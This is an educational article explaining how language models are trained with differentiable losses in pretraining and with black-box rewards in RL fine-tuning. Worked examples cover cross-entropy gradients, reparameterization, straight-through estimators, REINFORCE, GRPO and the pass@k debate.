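# Black-box reward and differentiable loss: two kinds of feedback in machine learning

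## Two kinds of feedback in training a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training finds good values for those numbers automatically. A training procedure runs the network, scores the result, and adjusts the numbers so that similar runs will score better next time. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained in several stages, and the scoring method varies among them. In the early stages, the procedure has the correct output and a formula for how far off the network was. In the later stages, something outside the network grades its answer, and the procedure receives only the grade.

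### Parameters, gradients and backpropagation

The adjustable numbers are the network's *parameters*, and θ is the usual symbol for all of them together. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a neural network as a set of small computing units, each of which takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its own weights and outputs one number. The parameters are these weights plus offsets called biases. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and the largest models have trillions.

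To improve θ, a training procedure must determine whether to raise or lower each parameter, and how strongly. The *loss* is a number that measures how badly the network did on an example. If we raise one parameter by 0.001, keep the others fixed, and run the network again, the loss might fall by 0.002. The derivative of the loss with respect to that parameter is then −2, meaning that the loss falls at a rate of 2 per unit increase in the parameter. A slightly higher value would therefore be an improvement. The *gradient* is the list of these derivatives, one per parameter.

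*Gradient descent* moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, computes a new gradient on new examples, and repeats. The moves have to be small because a derivative describes only the immediate neighborhood. Far from the current θ the loss may stop falling, or start to rise. (When the score is a reward, where more is better, the parameters move up the gradient instead of down it. The calculus is the same.)

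Measuring the derivatives by nudging one parameter at a time would take 405 billion extra runs of Llama 3.1 405B for a single training step. *Backpropagation* computes all of them in one backward sweep, using the chain rule. If a small increase in a weight raises a unit's output three times as much, and an increase in that output raises the loss twice as much, then the loss rises 3 × 2 = 6 times as much as the weight. The sweep starts at the output and works back layer by layer, multiplying these local rates together and adding up the contributions wherever several paths meet. One sweep is enough because it reuses each intermediate result for every weight further back.

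Backpropagation can carry a derivative from a network's output back to its parameters, but it needs a derivative at the output to start from. That derivative has to come from the way the training procedure scores the output.

### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

The neural network behind a chatbot outputs a list of probabilities, not text. Jurafsky and Martin define a language model as a system that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In their example, the words so far are "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with smaller probabilities for "your" and "that". The probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution.

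The units are *tokens*, which can be whole words or parts of words. English text splits mostly into whole words because English makes up so much of the data. Text in other languages splits into smaller pieces. For example, the 12 German words in the title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy become 27 tokens, including three for *Trägheit* (inertia).

The computer turns the probabilities into text by *sampling*. It draws a random number and uses it to pick a token in proportion to the probabilities, so "all" comes up in about 44 draws out of 100. It then adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating these steps until it draws a special token that marks the end of the response. The probability of a longer stretch of text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. After "So long and thanks for all", the word "the"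 has a probability of 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

Sampling matters for what follows because its output changes in jumps. A training step that shifts the parameters slightly might change a probability from 0.44 to 0.441, and calculus handles such small changes well. But the sampled token is either "all" or "the", with nothing in between.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

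*Pretraining* comes first. Jurafsky and Martin compare it to a game devised by Claude Shannon, in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and is told the right answer after every miss. Pretraining uses enormous quantities of text, mostly from the web (over 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B). At each position, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training procedure updates θ to make the token that actually comes next more probable in that context. The text itself supplies the right answers, so no one has to write them.

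A model fresh from pretraining is good at continuing documents but rather bad at answering questions. Asked for the capital of France, it might go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, an example from the *RLHF Book* (Lambert, 2026), a text on reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Supervised fine-tuning*, or SFT, corrects this by training the model on a much smaller collection of instructions and good responses. SFT uses the same kind of token-by-token loss as pretraining, but computes it only on the tokens of the response, with the instruction as context.

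Then comes *RL fine-tuning*, where RL stands for reinforcement learning, and here the model itself writes the text on which it trains. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, boil the many published algorithms down to one outline:

1. Take some prompts from a collection.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the model.
3. Have an outside source, which may be people or a checking program, label the responses as good or bad.
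4. Update the model on the prompts, the responses and the labels.

The third step has two main varieties. For qualities such as helpfulness, which no program can check directly, developers collect human judgments about which of two responses is better. They then train a second network, a reward model, to predict those judgments, and use its scores in place of a person's. For mathematics and other subjects with clear right answers, a program can check the response. One of Jurafsky and Martin's examples is a word problem about a man who buys two large pizzas of 16 slices each and two small ones of 8 each, and eats every slice. The answer is 48, so the program can give a reward of 1 to any response that ends in 48 and 0 to any other.

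A complete response sampled in this way is a *rollout*. Lambert points out that the reward usually applies to the whole rollout, however many tokens it contains. If a response sets up the pizza problem correctly and multiplies correctly but makes a mistake in the final addition, it gets a single reward of 0, which applies to the correct steps as well as the mistake.

RL fine-tuning initially used a small share of the total training computation. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made training on checkable answers popular, took about 147,000 hours of processor time, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million hours used to pretrain its base model. Lambert reports that the share has grown quickly since.

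The order of the stages also matters. Davis and Recht note that if neither the model nor its engineers can produce a correct answer to a question, fine-tuning on correct answers cannot make progress, however sophisticated the algorithm. A network with random parameters would output random tokens, so a checker that requires a sensible solution ending in "48" would almost always return zero. Pretraining and SFT improve the model enough that some of its rollouts succeed.

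### Instructive and evaluative feedback

Reinforcement learning has two standard terms for the contrast between these stages. *Instructive feedback* is the correct output, which is the same whatever the learner did. *Evaluative feedback* is a score for the output the learner actually produced. The score does not identify the correct output or show whether another output would have done better.

Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, illustrate evaluative feedback with a person looking for mobile phone reception in an unfamiliar place. The person walks around and watches the signal indicator. Each reading rates the current spot but does not show where the best spot is or, most importantly here, which way to walk. The person can only find out whether reception is better across the road by crossing it, and it may well be worse. In the instructive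 version of the task, someone who knows the area points out the places with the best reception.

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) use instructive feedback. The text contains the correct next token, so the training procedure can compare the network's probabilities with it directly. Suppose the correct token is "all" and the network gave it a probability of 0.44. A known formula gives the loss for that probability, so the procedure can also calculate the loss at 0.45 or 0.9 without running anything again. It therefore has the slope of the loss as well as its value.

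RL fine-tuning uses evaluative feedback. The pizza checker gives a 0 to a response that ends in 46, one that ends in 47, and one that ends in a pizza recipe, so the score doesn't show that the correct answer is 48. The checker has 48 stored inside it, but the update to the parameters uses the score, not that number. If the developers had a full worked solution and wanted the model to reproduce it token by token, they could use SFT, and the feedback would be instructive again.

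The two kinds of feedback are not interchangeable. Barto and Dietterich observe that any task with correct answers can be turned into a task with rewards by withholding the answers and giving higher scores to outputs with smaller losses, though it is not clear to them why anyone would want to, since the result is a harder problem. They find no general method for turning rewards into correct answers. A collection of scores does not include the best output unless someone has already tried it.

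### The step from output to score

The early stages of training and the standard ways of fine-tuning a language model by reinforcement learning both use gradients and backpropagation, so knowing that a model learns by gradient descent does not settle which kind of feedback it received. Davis and Recht show that both updates contain the gradient of the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a piece of text. On their account, most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning, "with the catch" that the model under training generates the outputs. Some other methods instead try random changes and keep the ones that work.

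The two kinds of feedback differ in the step from the network's output to the score. In pretraining, the output is a set of probabilities, and a formula turns them into a loss. Every step from the parameters to the loss is smooth, so backpropagation can start at the loss and apply the chain rule back to the parameters. This is a *differentiable loss*, a numerical error that the training procedure can differentiate with respect to the model's output.

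In RL fine-tuning, backpropagation cannot compute the gradient of the score with respect to the model's parameters, for two reasons. First, sampling turns smoothly varying probabilities into discrete tokens. Second, the grader that scores the finished text returns a number with no derivative. If the last token of a correct answer changes from "48" to "49", the reward drops from 1 to 0, with no slope between them to follow. This is a *black-box reward*, a score observed for one output, with no derivative to show how another output would have scored.

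The network assigns a probability to the text it writes, and that probability depends smoothly on the network's parameters. The training procedure can therefore use backpropagation to find the direction in parameter space that would make the text more probable. The grader supplies only a number, the reward, which determines how far to move the parameters in that direction.

People often compare the training of AI systems to evolution or conditioning, and for reinforcement learning (RL) both comparisons have a real basis. The word "reinforcement" comes from psychologists' experiments on *operant conditioning*, in which the consequences of an animal's action change how often the animal repeats it. Barto and Dietterich also group trial-and-error learning with evolution, because both try out variants and keep the better ones. The claim at issue is that it is better to classify learning by whether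 the feedback is a differentiable loss or a black-box reward than to call all training "evolution" or "conditioning". On this view, pretraining and RL fine-tuning are different kinds of learning, even though both change the same parameters by backpropagation.

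## How a differentiable loss trains a model

Pretraining repeats one calculation hundreds of thousands of times, each time on different text. A short example sentence is enough to show how the calculation works.

### From context to loss

Suppose the text is "She fed the fish" and the network has processed "She fed the". To keep the arithmetic simple, let the vocabulary contain only the tokens "cat", "dog" and "fish".

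The network turns the context into a list of numbers called the *hidden state*. Its last layer, the output layer, holds a list of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The computer multiplies the hidden state by a token's weights, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score for that token. These scores are called *logits* and can be any real number. For example, the logits might be 1.95 for "cat", 0.69 for "dog" and 0 for "fish".

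A function called *softmax* turns logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. Here the results are about 7, 2 and 1, which add up to 10, so the probabilities are about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

The loss is the *cross-entropy*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. For "fish", the loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. If the text had said "cat", the loss would have been only 0.36. The loss is zero when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) writes the loss for a longer passage as the sum of these terms over its positions.

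The model never samples a token in this procedure, so there is no random draw between the parameters and the loss. If it were generating text, it would draw "cat" seven times out of ten and continue from "She fed the cat". In pretraining, the next context is "She fed the fish" however improbable "fish" was, because the training text supplies both the contexts and the correct next tokens.

### The gradient of cross-entropy

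Write z for a logit. The logarithm of a fraction is a difference of logarithms, so the loss in the example is

ln(e^z(cat) + e^z(dog) + e^z(fish)) − z(fish).

The derivative of the first term with respect to any logit is e to the power of that logit, divided by the total. This is the token's probability. The second term adds −1 to the derivative for "fish" and 0 to the others. The gradient is therefore p − y, where p is the list of probabilities and y is a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token.

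| Token | Probability (p) | Target (y) | Gradient (p − y) | Direction of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| dog | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| fish | 0.1 | 1 | −0.9 | +0.9 |

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it pushes the logits in the direction (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9). If we add those amounts to the logits, the probabilities become 0.46, 0.22 and 0.32, and the loss falls from 2.30 to 1.12. "Dog" becomes slightly more probable even though its logit fell, because the logit for "cat" fell much further.

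A single example thus gives a correction for every alternative, so training can lower the logit of "cat" without first having the model output "cat" and observing the result. A real vocabulary gives many more corrections. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on a family of large Chinese models, gives a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so each position in the text yields about 128,000 derivatives at the logits.

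The less probable the correct token was, the larger the correction. Its logit gets a push of 1 − p, which is 0.9 for "fish" but would have been 0.3 for "cat", and is only 0.001 for a token that already has a probability of 0.999. The push has this size because the loss uses a logarithm. A proof in *Efficient Token-Level Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Models via Velocity Alignment* (2026) applies the chain rule in two stages, from the loss to the probabilities and from the probabilities to the logits. For "fish", the slope of −ln p is −1/0.1 = −10, and the slope of the probability with respect to its own logit is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so their product is −0.9. If training raised the probability itself instead of its logarithm, the push on "fish" would be only 0.09, and a correct token with a probability of one in a thousand would hardly move.

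### From the logits back to the parameters

Backpropagation now carries p − y into the network. *From Projection to Prediction* (2025) gives the calculation at the output layer. The gradient for each token's output weights is the hidden state multiplied by that token's entry in p − y. The gradient for the hidden state is the sum of all the tokens' output weights, each multiplied by that token's entry. In the example, this is 0.7 times the weights for "cat", plus 0.2 times those for "dog", minus 0.9 times those for "fish". A step against this gradient moves the hidden state toward "fish" and away from "cat" and "dog". Backpropagation then computes how the earlier layers would have to change to move the hidden state this way.

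But the hidden state is much smaller than the vocabulary. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro it has 7,168 numbers, so it cannot carry 128,000 separate corrections. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, measured how much of the gradient is lost in five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3. If the gradient at the logits is drawn as an arrow, the part lost in the output layer is 95–99% as long as the whole arrow. The surviving part points only loosely in the original direction, with a cosine similarity of mostly 0.1 to 0.3 (1 would mean the same direction, and 0 a right angle).

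To test whether this matters, Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters with the same main network but with output layers squeezed to different widths, from 32 to 4,096. The widest model reached the narrowest one's final loss 16 times faster. The claim that one example corrects every alternative is therefore exactly true of the logits and the output weights, but the rest of the network receives a heavily compressed version of the correction. In Llama 3.1 70B, the most important entry, the push on the observed token, kept its sign after compression.

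In the last stage, the update, the computer averages the gradients over a batch of text and applies an *optimizer*, a rule for turning gradients into small parameter changes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million, which required at least about 350,000 updates.

### Averaging over the corpus

The aim of pretraining is a low average loss over the whole *corpus*, the collection of training text, rather than on one sentence or one batch. For a corpus of N examples, the average loss is

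L(θ) = (1/N) × (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example N).

The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, and 1/N is a constant, so the gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients. This works because the corpus does not depend on the parameters. Changing θ changes the loss on "She fed the fish", but not how often the sentence occurs. Weber, Heess and colleagues (2019), in *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs*, likewise write the supervised loss as an average over a data distribution that does not contain θ. Since the full gradient is an average over the corpus, a batch chosen at random from the corpus gives a gradient that is right on average.

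Averaging also handles contexts with several good continuations. Teoh treats the token in the text as one sample from the true distribution of next tokens. Suppose "She fed the" occurs 1,000 times in the corpus, followed by "cat" 700 times, "dog" 200 times and "fish" 100 times. If the model gives these words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it is exactly right, but each occurrence still pushes those probabilities. The logit for "fish" gets 100 pushes of +0.9 and 900 pushes of −0.1, which cancel. Teoh notes that this sampling noise remains no matter how large the model is or how long it trains.

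Moving the derivative inside the average is harder when the average is over the model's own outputs, because changing θ then changes how often each output occurs. If the score of a finished text is fixed, as with a black-box reward, θ can affect the average score only through this change in frequency, and a derivative taken inside the average would miss it.

### The pathwise gradient

For some kinds of output, there is a way to sample from the model and still use the chain rule. Suppose a network controls a continuous quantity x, such as a steering angle, by outputting the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution. The computer can draw x in two stages. It first draws a random number ε from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and then computes

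x = μ + σε.

The result has the same distribution as a direct draw. But the randomness now comes from ε, which does not depend on the parameters, and x is an ordinary smooth function of μ and σ. This is the *reparameterization trick*. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, describe it as pushing the parameters out of the distribution and into the function that scores the output. The distribution of ε is then as fixed as the corpus was, so the derivative can move inside the average again:

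gradient of the average of f(x) = average of f′(x) × dx/dθ.

For example, let the loss be f(x) = (x − 3)², with μ = 1 and σ = 1, and suppose the computer draws ε = 0.5. Then x = μ + σε = 1.5, the loss is 2.25, and its slope is 2 × (1.5 − 3) = −3. Raising μ raises x by the same amount, so the derivative with respect to μ is −3. Raising σ raises x by only half as much, since ε is 0.5, so that derivative is −1.5. This single draw shows that a slightly larger x would have a lower loss, even though the network never produced one. Averaged over all draws, the derivative with respect to μ is −4, which matches the derivative of the exact average loss, (μ − 3)² + σ².

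This is the *pathwise gradient* in its strict sense, a gradient computed by applying the chain rule through a sampled output and the function that scores it. Pretraining also applies the chain rule throughout, but it is pathwise only in a looser sense because the model doesn't sample an output.

The strict method requires a known, differentiable scoring function, since the calculation needs f′(x) and not just f(x). It also requires the sampled output to be continuous and to vary smoothly with the parameters.

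### Why a sampled token breaks the path

We can try the same trick on "cat", "dog" and "fish". Let ε be a random number between 0 and 1, and output "cat" if it is below 0.7, "dog" if it is between 0.7 and 0.9, and "fish" if it is above 0.9. This samples the tokens with the right probabilities. But if ε is 0.65 and a training step raises the probability of "cat" from 0.7 to 0.701, the output is still "cat", so the derivative is zero. The output changes only when a threshold crosses ε, and then it jumps. Weber and colleagues point out that reparametrization is always possible, but that it can't always be made differentiable.

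The average score does change smoothly, though. If "fish" scores 1 and the other tokens score 0, the average score is the probability of "fish", so it rises as that probability rises. The derivative along each path is still zero, so averaging those derivatives gives zero instead of the correct derivative of the average score.

We can compute the exact gradient by scoring every possible output, multiplying each score by the derivative of that output's probability, and adding the results. Wang and Bui (2026) point out in *Beyond ReinMax* that this requires one evaluation of the scoring function per possible output. This is easy when the output is one of three tokens, but a 100-token answer from a vocabulary of 128,000 has more than 10^510 possibilities.

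### Gumbel-softmax and straight-through estimates

One workaround replaces the sampled token with a blend of tokens. In *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) start from a known sampling method that adds a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability, then chooses the token with the largest total. This method selects each token with exactly its original probability. But the choice still switches abruptly from one token to another, so Jang and colleagues replace it with a softmax of the totals, each divided by a *temperature* τ.

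Suppose the random numbers are 0.1 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.3 for "fish". Ordinary sampling would then choose "cat". Gumbel-softmax with a temperature of 1 gives a blend of 53% "cat", 37% "dog" and 9% "fish", and with a temperature of 0.1 it gives 97% "cat" and 3% "dog". The blend changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, so backpropagation can go through it. But in use the model will output a single token, so the gradient is for a different problem. Lowering the temperature brings the blend closer to a single token but makes the gradients vary more from draw to draw. Jang and colleagues suggest starting with a high temperature and lowering it during training, though not to zero.

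The *straight-through estimator* keeps the real sample. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, introduced it for units that output either 0 or 1. The forward run uses the sampled value, and the backward sweep treats the sampling step as if it had passed the probability through unchanged. (A combined version uses a real token in the forward run and the Gumbel-softmax blend in the backward sweep.)

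The straight-through estimate is *biased*, meaning wrong even on average, and it can have the wrong sign. Suppose a unit outputs x = 1 with probability p and x = 0 otherwise, and the cost is (x − 0.4)². An output of 1 costs 0.36 and an output of 0 costs 0.16, so the best p is 0, and the true derivative of the average cost with respect to p is +0.20. The straight-through estimator uses the slope of the cost at the sampled value, which is 1.2 at x = 1 and −0.8 at x = 0. When p is 0.1, these average to −0.6, so training raises p when it should lower it, and p settles at 0.4.

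The error comes from using a slope, which describes a tiny change, in place of the difference between two separate outputs. ReinMax, a newer method that Wang and Bui set out to improve, averages the slopes at both outputs. In this example that gives (1.2 − 0.8)/2 = 0.20, which is exactly right only because the cost is quadratic. ReinMax is noisier than straight-through. In Wang and Bui's test on a small image model, its estimates had a standard deviation of 7.4, compared with 2.7 for straight-through.

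A biased gradient can still be useful if it points roughly downhill. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) argues this and reports that straight-through gradients worked well in its applications. Jang and colleagues' results are more mixed. On a model of handwritten digits with 20 ten-way choices, Gumbel-softmax reached a loss of 101.5. Plain straight-through reached 110.9, no better than the 110.6 of a method that uses the score's value but not its slope.

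Both workarounds also need a scoring function with a slope. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) warns that the bias is especially troublesome when the score exists only for discrete outputs. For example, a program that checks whether an answer is 48 has no score for an answer that is 97% "48" and 3% "49". A reward model can process such a blend of tokens because it is a neural network. Nel (2026), in *GRADE*, uses a reward model's slope to train a language model on human preferences, backpropagating through blended tokens. The score is still called a reward, but the training procedure uses it as a differentiable loss.

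## How a black-box reward trains a model

With a black-box reward, training can raise the average reward only by changing how often the model produces each answer. The standard method estimates the effect of such changes from a few sampled answers and their rewards.

### The score-function gradient

Write p(y) for the probability that the model produces an output y, and R(y) for the reward that the grader gives it. The average reward is a sum over all possible outputs:

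J(θ) = Σ p(y) R(y).

Only the probabilities depend on θ. With ∇ for the gradient with respect to θ, this gives

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇p(y).

As before, the exact formula has one term for every possible output, which is hopeless for text. We would like to replace the sum with an average over a few samples. A sample average weights each output by its probability, though, and the formula now contains ∇p(y) where p(y) used to be. The derivative of a logarithm fixes this. Since

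∇ log p(y) = ∇p(y) / p(y),

we can replace ∇p(y) with p(y) ∇ log p(y), which gives

∇J = Σ p(y) R(y) ∇ log p(y).

The right-hand side is the average of R(y) ∇ log p(y) over the model's own outputs. So the training procedure can sample an output, get its reward, use backpropagation to find the gradient of the output's log-probability, and multiply that gradient by the reward. The result is noisy but right on average, and computing it takes only one sample.

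Statisticians call ∇ log p(y) the *score*, so this estimate is called the *score-function gradient*. (This score is unrelated to the grader's score.) Mohamed and colleagues trace the estimate to several groups in the 1960s, including one working on the design of stable nuclear reactors. In the 1980s, researchers studying queues derived it again and called it the *likelihood ratio method*. Ronald Williams developed it for reinforcement learning in 1992 under the name *REINFORCE*, still its usual name in work on language models.

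Since the reward enters the formula only as a multiplier, any grader that returns a number can be used. The grader can be a unit test (a short program that runs a piece of code and checks the result), a physics simulator or a person with a rating form. A response that receives a reward of 1 produces the same update whether the reward came from a unit test or a person.

This makes it possible to train on tasks for which nobody has written good answers. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, points out that people find it much easier to pick the best of several responses than to write a good one.

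### Three tokens and one reward

After "She fed the", the model gives "cat", "dog" and "fish" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. This time there is no training text. The model samples a token, and a grader gives a reward of 1 for "fish" and 0 for anything else.

The gradient of a token's log-probability is the cross-entropy gradient with its sign reversed. For "fish" it is (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9), in the order cat, dog, fish. When the model samples "fish", the reward is 1 and the step equals this gradient. When it samples "cat" or "dog", the reward is 0 and so is the step. Nine samples in ten therefore leave the model unchanged, and the average step is a tenth of the "fish" step, or (−0.07, −0.02, +0.09).

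Samples are wasted partly because of where zero happens to lie on the reward scale. A grader that gave −1 for a wrong token and 0 for "fish" would rank the outputs the same way, but then only the wrong tokens would produce a step. Training procedures remove this dependence by subtracting a reference reward, the *baseline*, from every reward. The result is called the *advantage*.

Subtracting a constant b does not change the average step. Its contribution to the average is

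Σ p(y) b ∇ log p(y) = b Σ ∇p(y) = b ∇ Σ p(y) = b ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so no change in the parameters can raise all of them, and adding the same bonus to every output's reward doesn't change the expected gradient. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that the baseline may depend on the prompt and even on other samples, as long as it is independent of the output whose reward it adjusts.

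A natural choice is the average reward, which is 0.1 here. The three possible steps are then:

| Sampled token | Chance | Advantage | Step for cat | Step for dog | Step for fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| dog | 0.2 | −0.1 | +0.07 | −0.08 | +0.01 |
| fish | 0.1 | +0.9 | −0.63 | −0.18 | +0.81 |

These steps still average to (−0.07, −0.02, +0.09) when weighted by their probabilities. But every sample now produces a step, and the steps vary less around their average.

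The first row shows how little information a failure gives about the correct answer. When the model wrongly answers "cat", the procedure lowers "cat" and raises the alternatives in proportion to their probabilities. "Dog" is twice as probable as "fish", so it rises twice as much, even though it is also wrong.

### One reward for a whole rollout

For a complete response, p(y) is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so log p(y) is the sum of their logarithms. The gradient is also a sum, with one term per token, and the advantage multiplies every term, so every token in the response gets the same weight.

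In the pizza problem from earlier, a mistake in the final addition counted against the correct steps before it. A correct final answer can likewise reward mistakes made along the way. Suppose a rollout first calculates 2 × 16 as 34, then corrects this to 32 and finishes with the right answer, 48. Its advantage is positive, so the update makes the mistake more probable along with the rest of the rollout.

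This is the problem of *credit assignment*, and the basic method solves it by averaging over many rollouts. Correct multiplication turns up more often in rollouts that succeed than in ones that fail, so the upward pushes should outweigh the downward ones. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a version of this for whole chains of reasoning. Suppose a quarter of the responses to a prompt reason correctly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest reason incorrectly and reach it 30% of the time. The average reward is then 0.45. Correct reasoning has an average advantage of 0.9 − 0.45 = +0.45, and incorrect reasoning has an average advantage of 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15, even though the checker looks only at the final answer.

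The theorem assumes that sound reasoning succeeds more often than unsound reasoning. If some shortcut produced the accepted answer more reliably, the same arithmetic would favor the shortcut. The theorem also holds only on average, so a badly reasoned response that happens to end in the right answer still gets an advantage of +0.55.

Another approach gives each token its own advantage. *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), an older algorithm, does this with a second network that estimates how much reward to expect from an unfinished response. If the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when the model writes a wrong sum, that sum receives most of the penalty. But Han and Hu note that these estimates are often hard to get for language models, since the second network has to learn the value of every partial response.

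### The GRPO procedure

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) in 2024. It drops the second network and uses the other responses to the same prompt as the baseline. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls it the dominant algorithm for training on checkable answers, and newer methods such as DAPO and GSPO modify it. In outline, GRPO works like this:

1. Sample a group of responses to one prompt, often 8 or 16.
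2. Check each answer and give it a reward of 1 or 0.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage.
4. Multiply the gradient of every token's log-probability by the advantage of the response it belongs to, average over the group, and update the parameters.

Suppose 2 responses out of 8 are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct response has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Other groups of 8 give these values:

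| Correct responses | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success or a rare failure gets a large push. If the responses are all wrong or all right, each reward equals the average and the group gives no update. The standard deviation is then also zero, so implementations add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the objective somewhat, because it gives some prompts more weight than others.

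The group average includes the output's own reward, so it breaks the rule that a baseline must be independent of the output. Han and Hu show that this is harmless if one leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Using the group average instead of the average reward of the other outputs multiplies every step by the same factor, 7/8 for a group of 8, and a slightly larger step size makes up for this.

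The derivation assumed that the model being updated also wrote the samples, which is what *on-policy* means. In practice, a procedure may make several updates from one batch of rollouts, and after the first update the batch comes from a slightly outdated model. Even with identical parameters, the software that generates text and the software that computes gradients can produce slightly different probabilities. Training procedures correct for these mismatches by multiplying by the ratio of the new probability to the old one. PPO and its descendants also limit the effect of this ratio. Once a token in a successful response has become, say, 20% more probable than when the model sampled it, the procedure stops pushing its probability up.

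### Exploration

GRPO gives no update when every attempt in a group fails, so the model has to find a correct answer before training can reinforce it. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, about one in 125 groups of 8 attempts will contain a success. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, about one in 125,000 groups will.

The limit is slightly less strict for rewards of fixed size. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards of +1 and −1 without normalizing them within the group, so a group of failures still produces an update. In the three-token example, a reward of −1 for "cat" gives a step of (−0.3, +0.2, +0.1), which raises "fish" even though the model never sampled it, but raises "dog" more. Failures can move probability away from answers the model has tried, but they don't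 indicate which untried answer should receive it.

Even when the model finds correct answers, on-policy training favors the ones it already samples most often. Suppose "cat" and "fish" both earn a reward of 1 and "dog" earns 0. The average step is then +0.14 for "cat", −0.16 for "dog" and +0.02 for "fish". The step for "cat" is seven times as large as the step for "fish" because the model samples "cat" seven times as often. With each update, "cat" makes up a larger share of the correct answers. Chen and colleagues describe the same cycle in whole solutions, where the common route to an answer displaces the rarer ones.

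Many training procedures also subtract a penalty when the model's probabilities drift too far from those of a reference model, usually the one it started from. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that the usual form of this penalty limits the model to the kinds of outputs the reference model already produces, and proposes a different form that lets the model explore further.

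### The pass@k dispute

If training can reinforce only what the model samples, it might just make the model's existing abilities more reliable. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems the model solves in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. For example, a model might solve the two problems on a test with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.01 before training, and 0.9 and 0.0001 after. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the model almost certainly solves the first problem both before and after training, but its chance of solving the second falls from 92% to 2.5%, so pass@256 falls from 96% to 51%.

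Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which is RL fine-tuning on answers that a program can check. For mathematics, they mainly used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and tested each base model against a public version trained with GRPO. With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Tests on programming and on problems with images gave similar curves.

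Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model sample its correct solutions more efficiently, but does not give it new ones. They also found that a base model gave high probability to the solutions its trained version wrote, though they checked this on only two problems. They then tested *distillation* by supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by the stronger model DeepSeek R1, and the distilled model beat its base model at every k. This fits the account of exploration above, because a worked solution in the training data can raise the probability of steps that the model would almost never have sampled.

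One objection is that a base model might reach correct answers by luck. Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct. They used another language model to judge the reasoning, and compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO. The trained model scored higher at every k up to 1,024.

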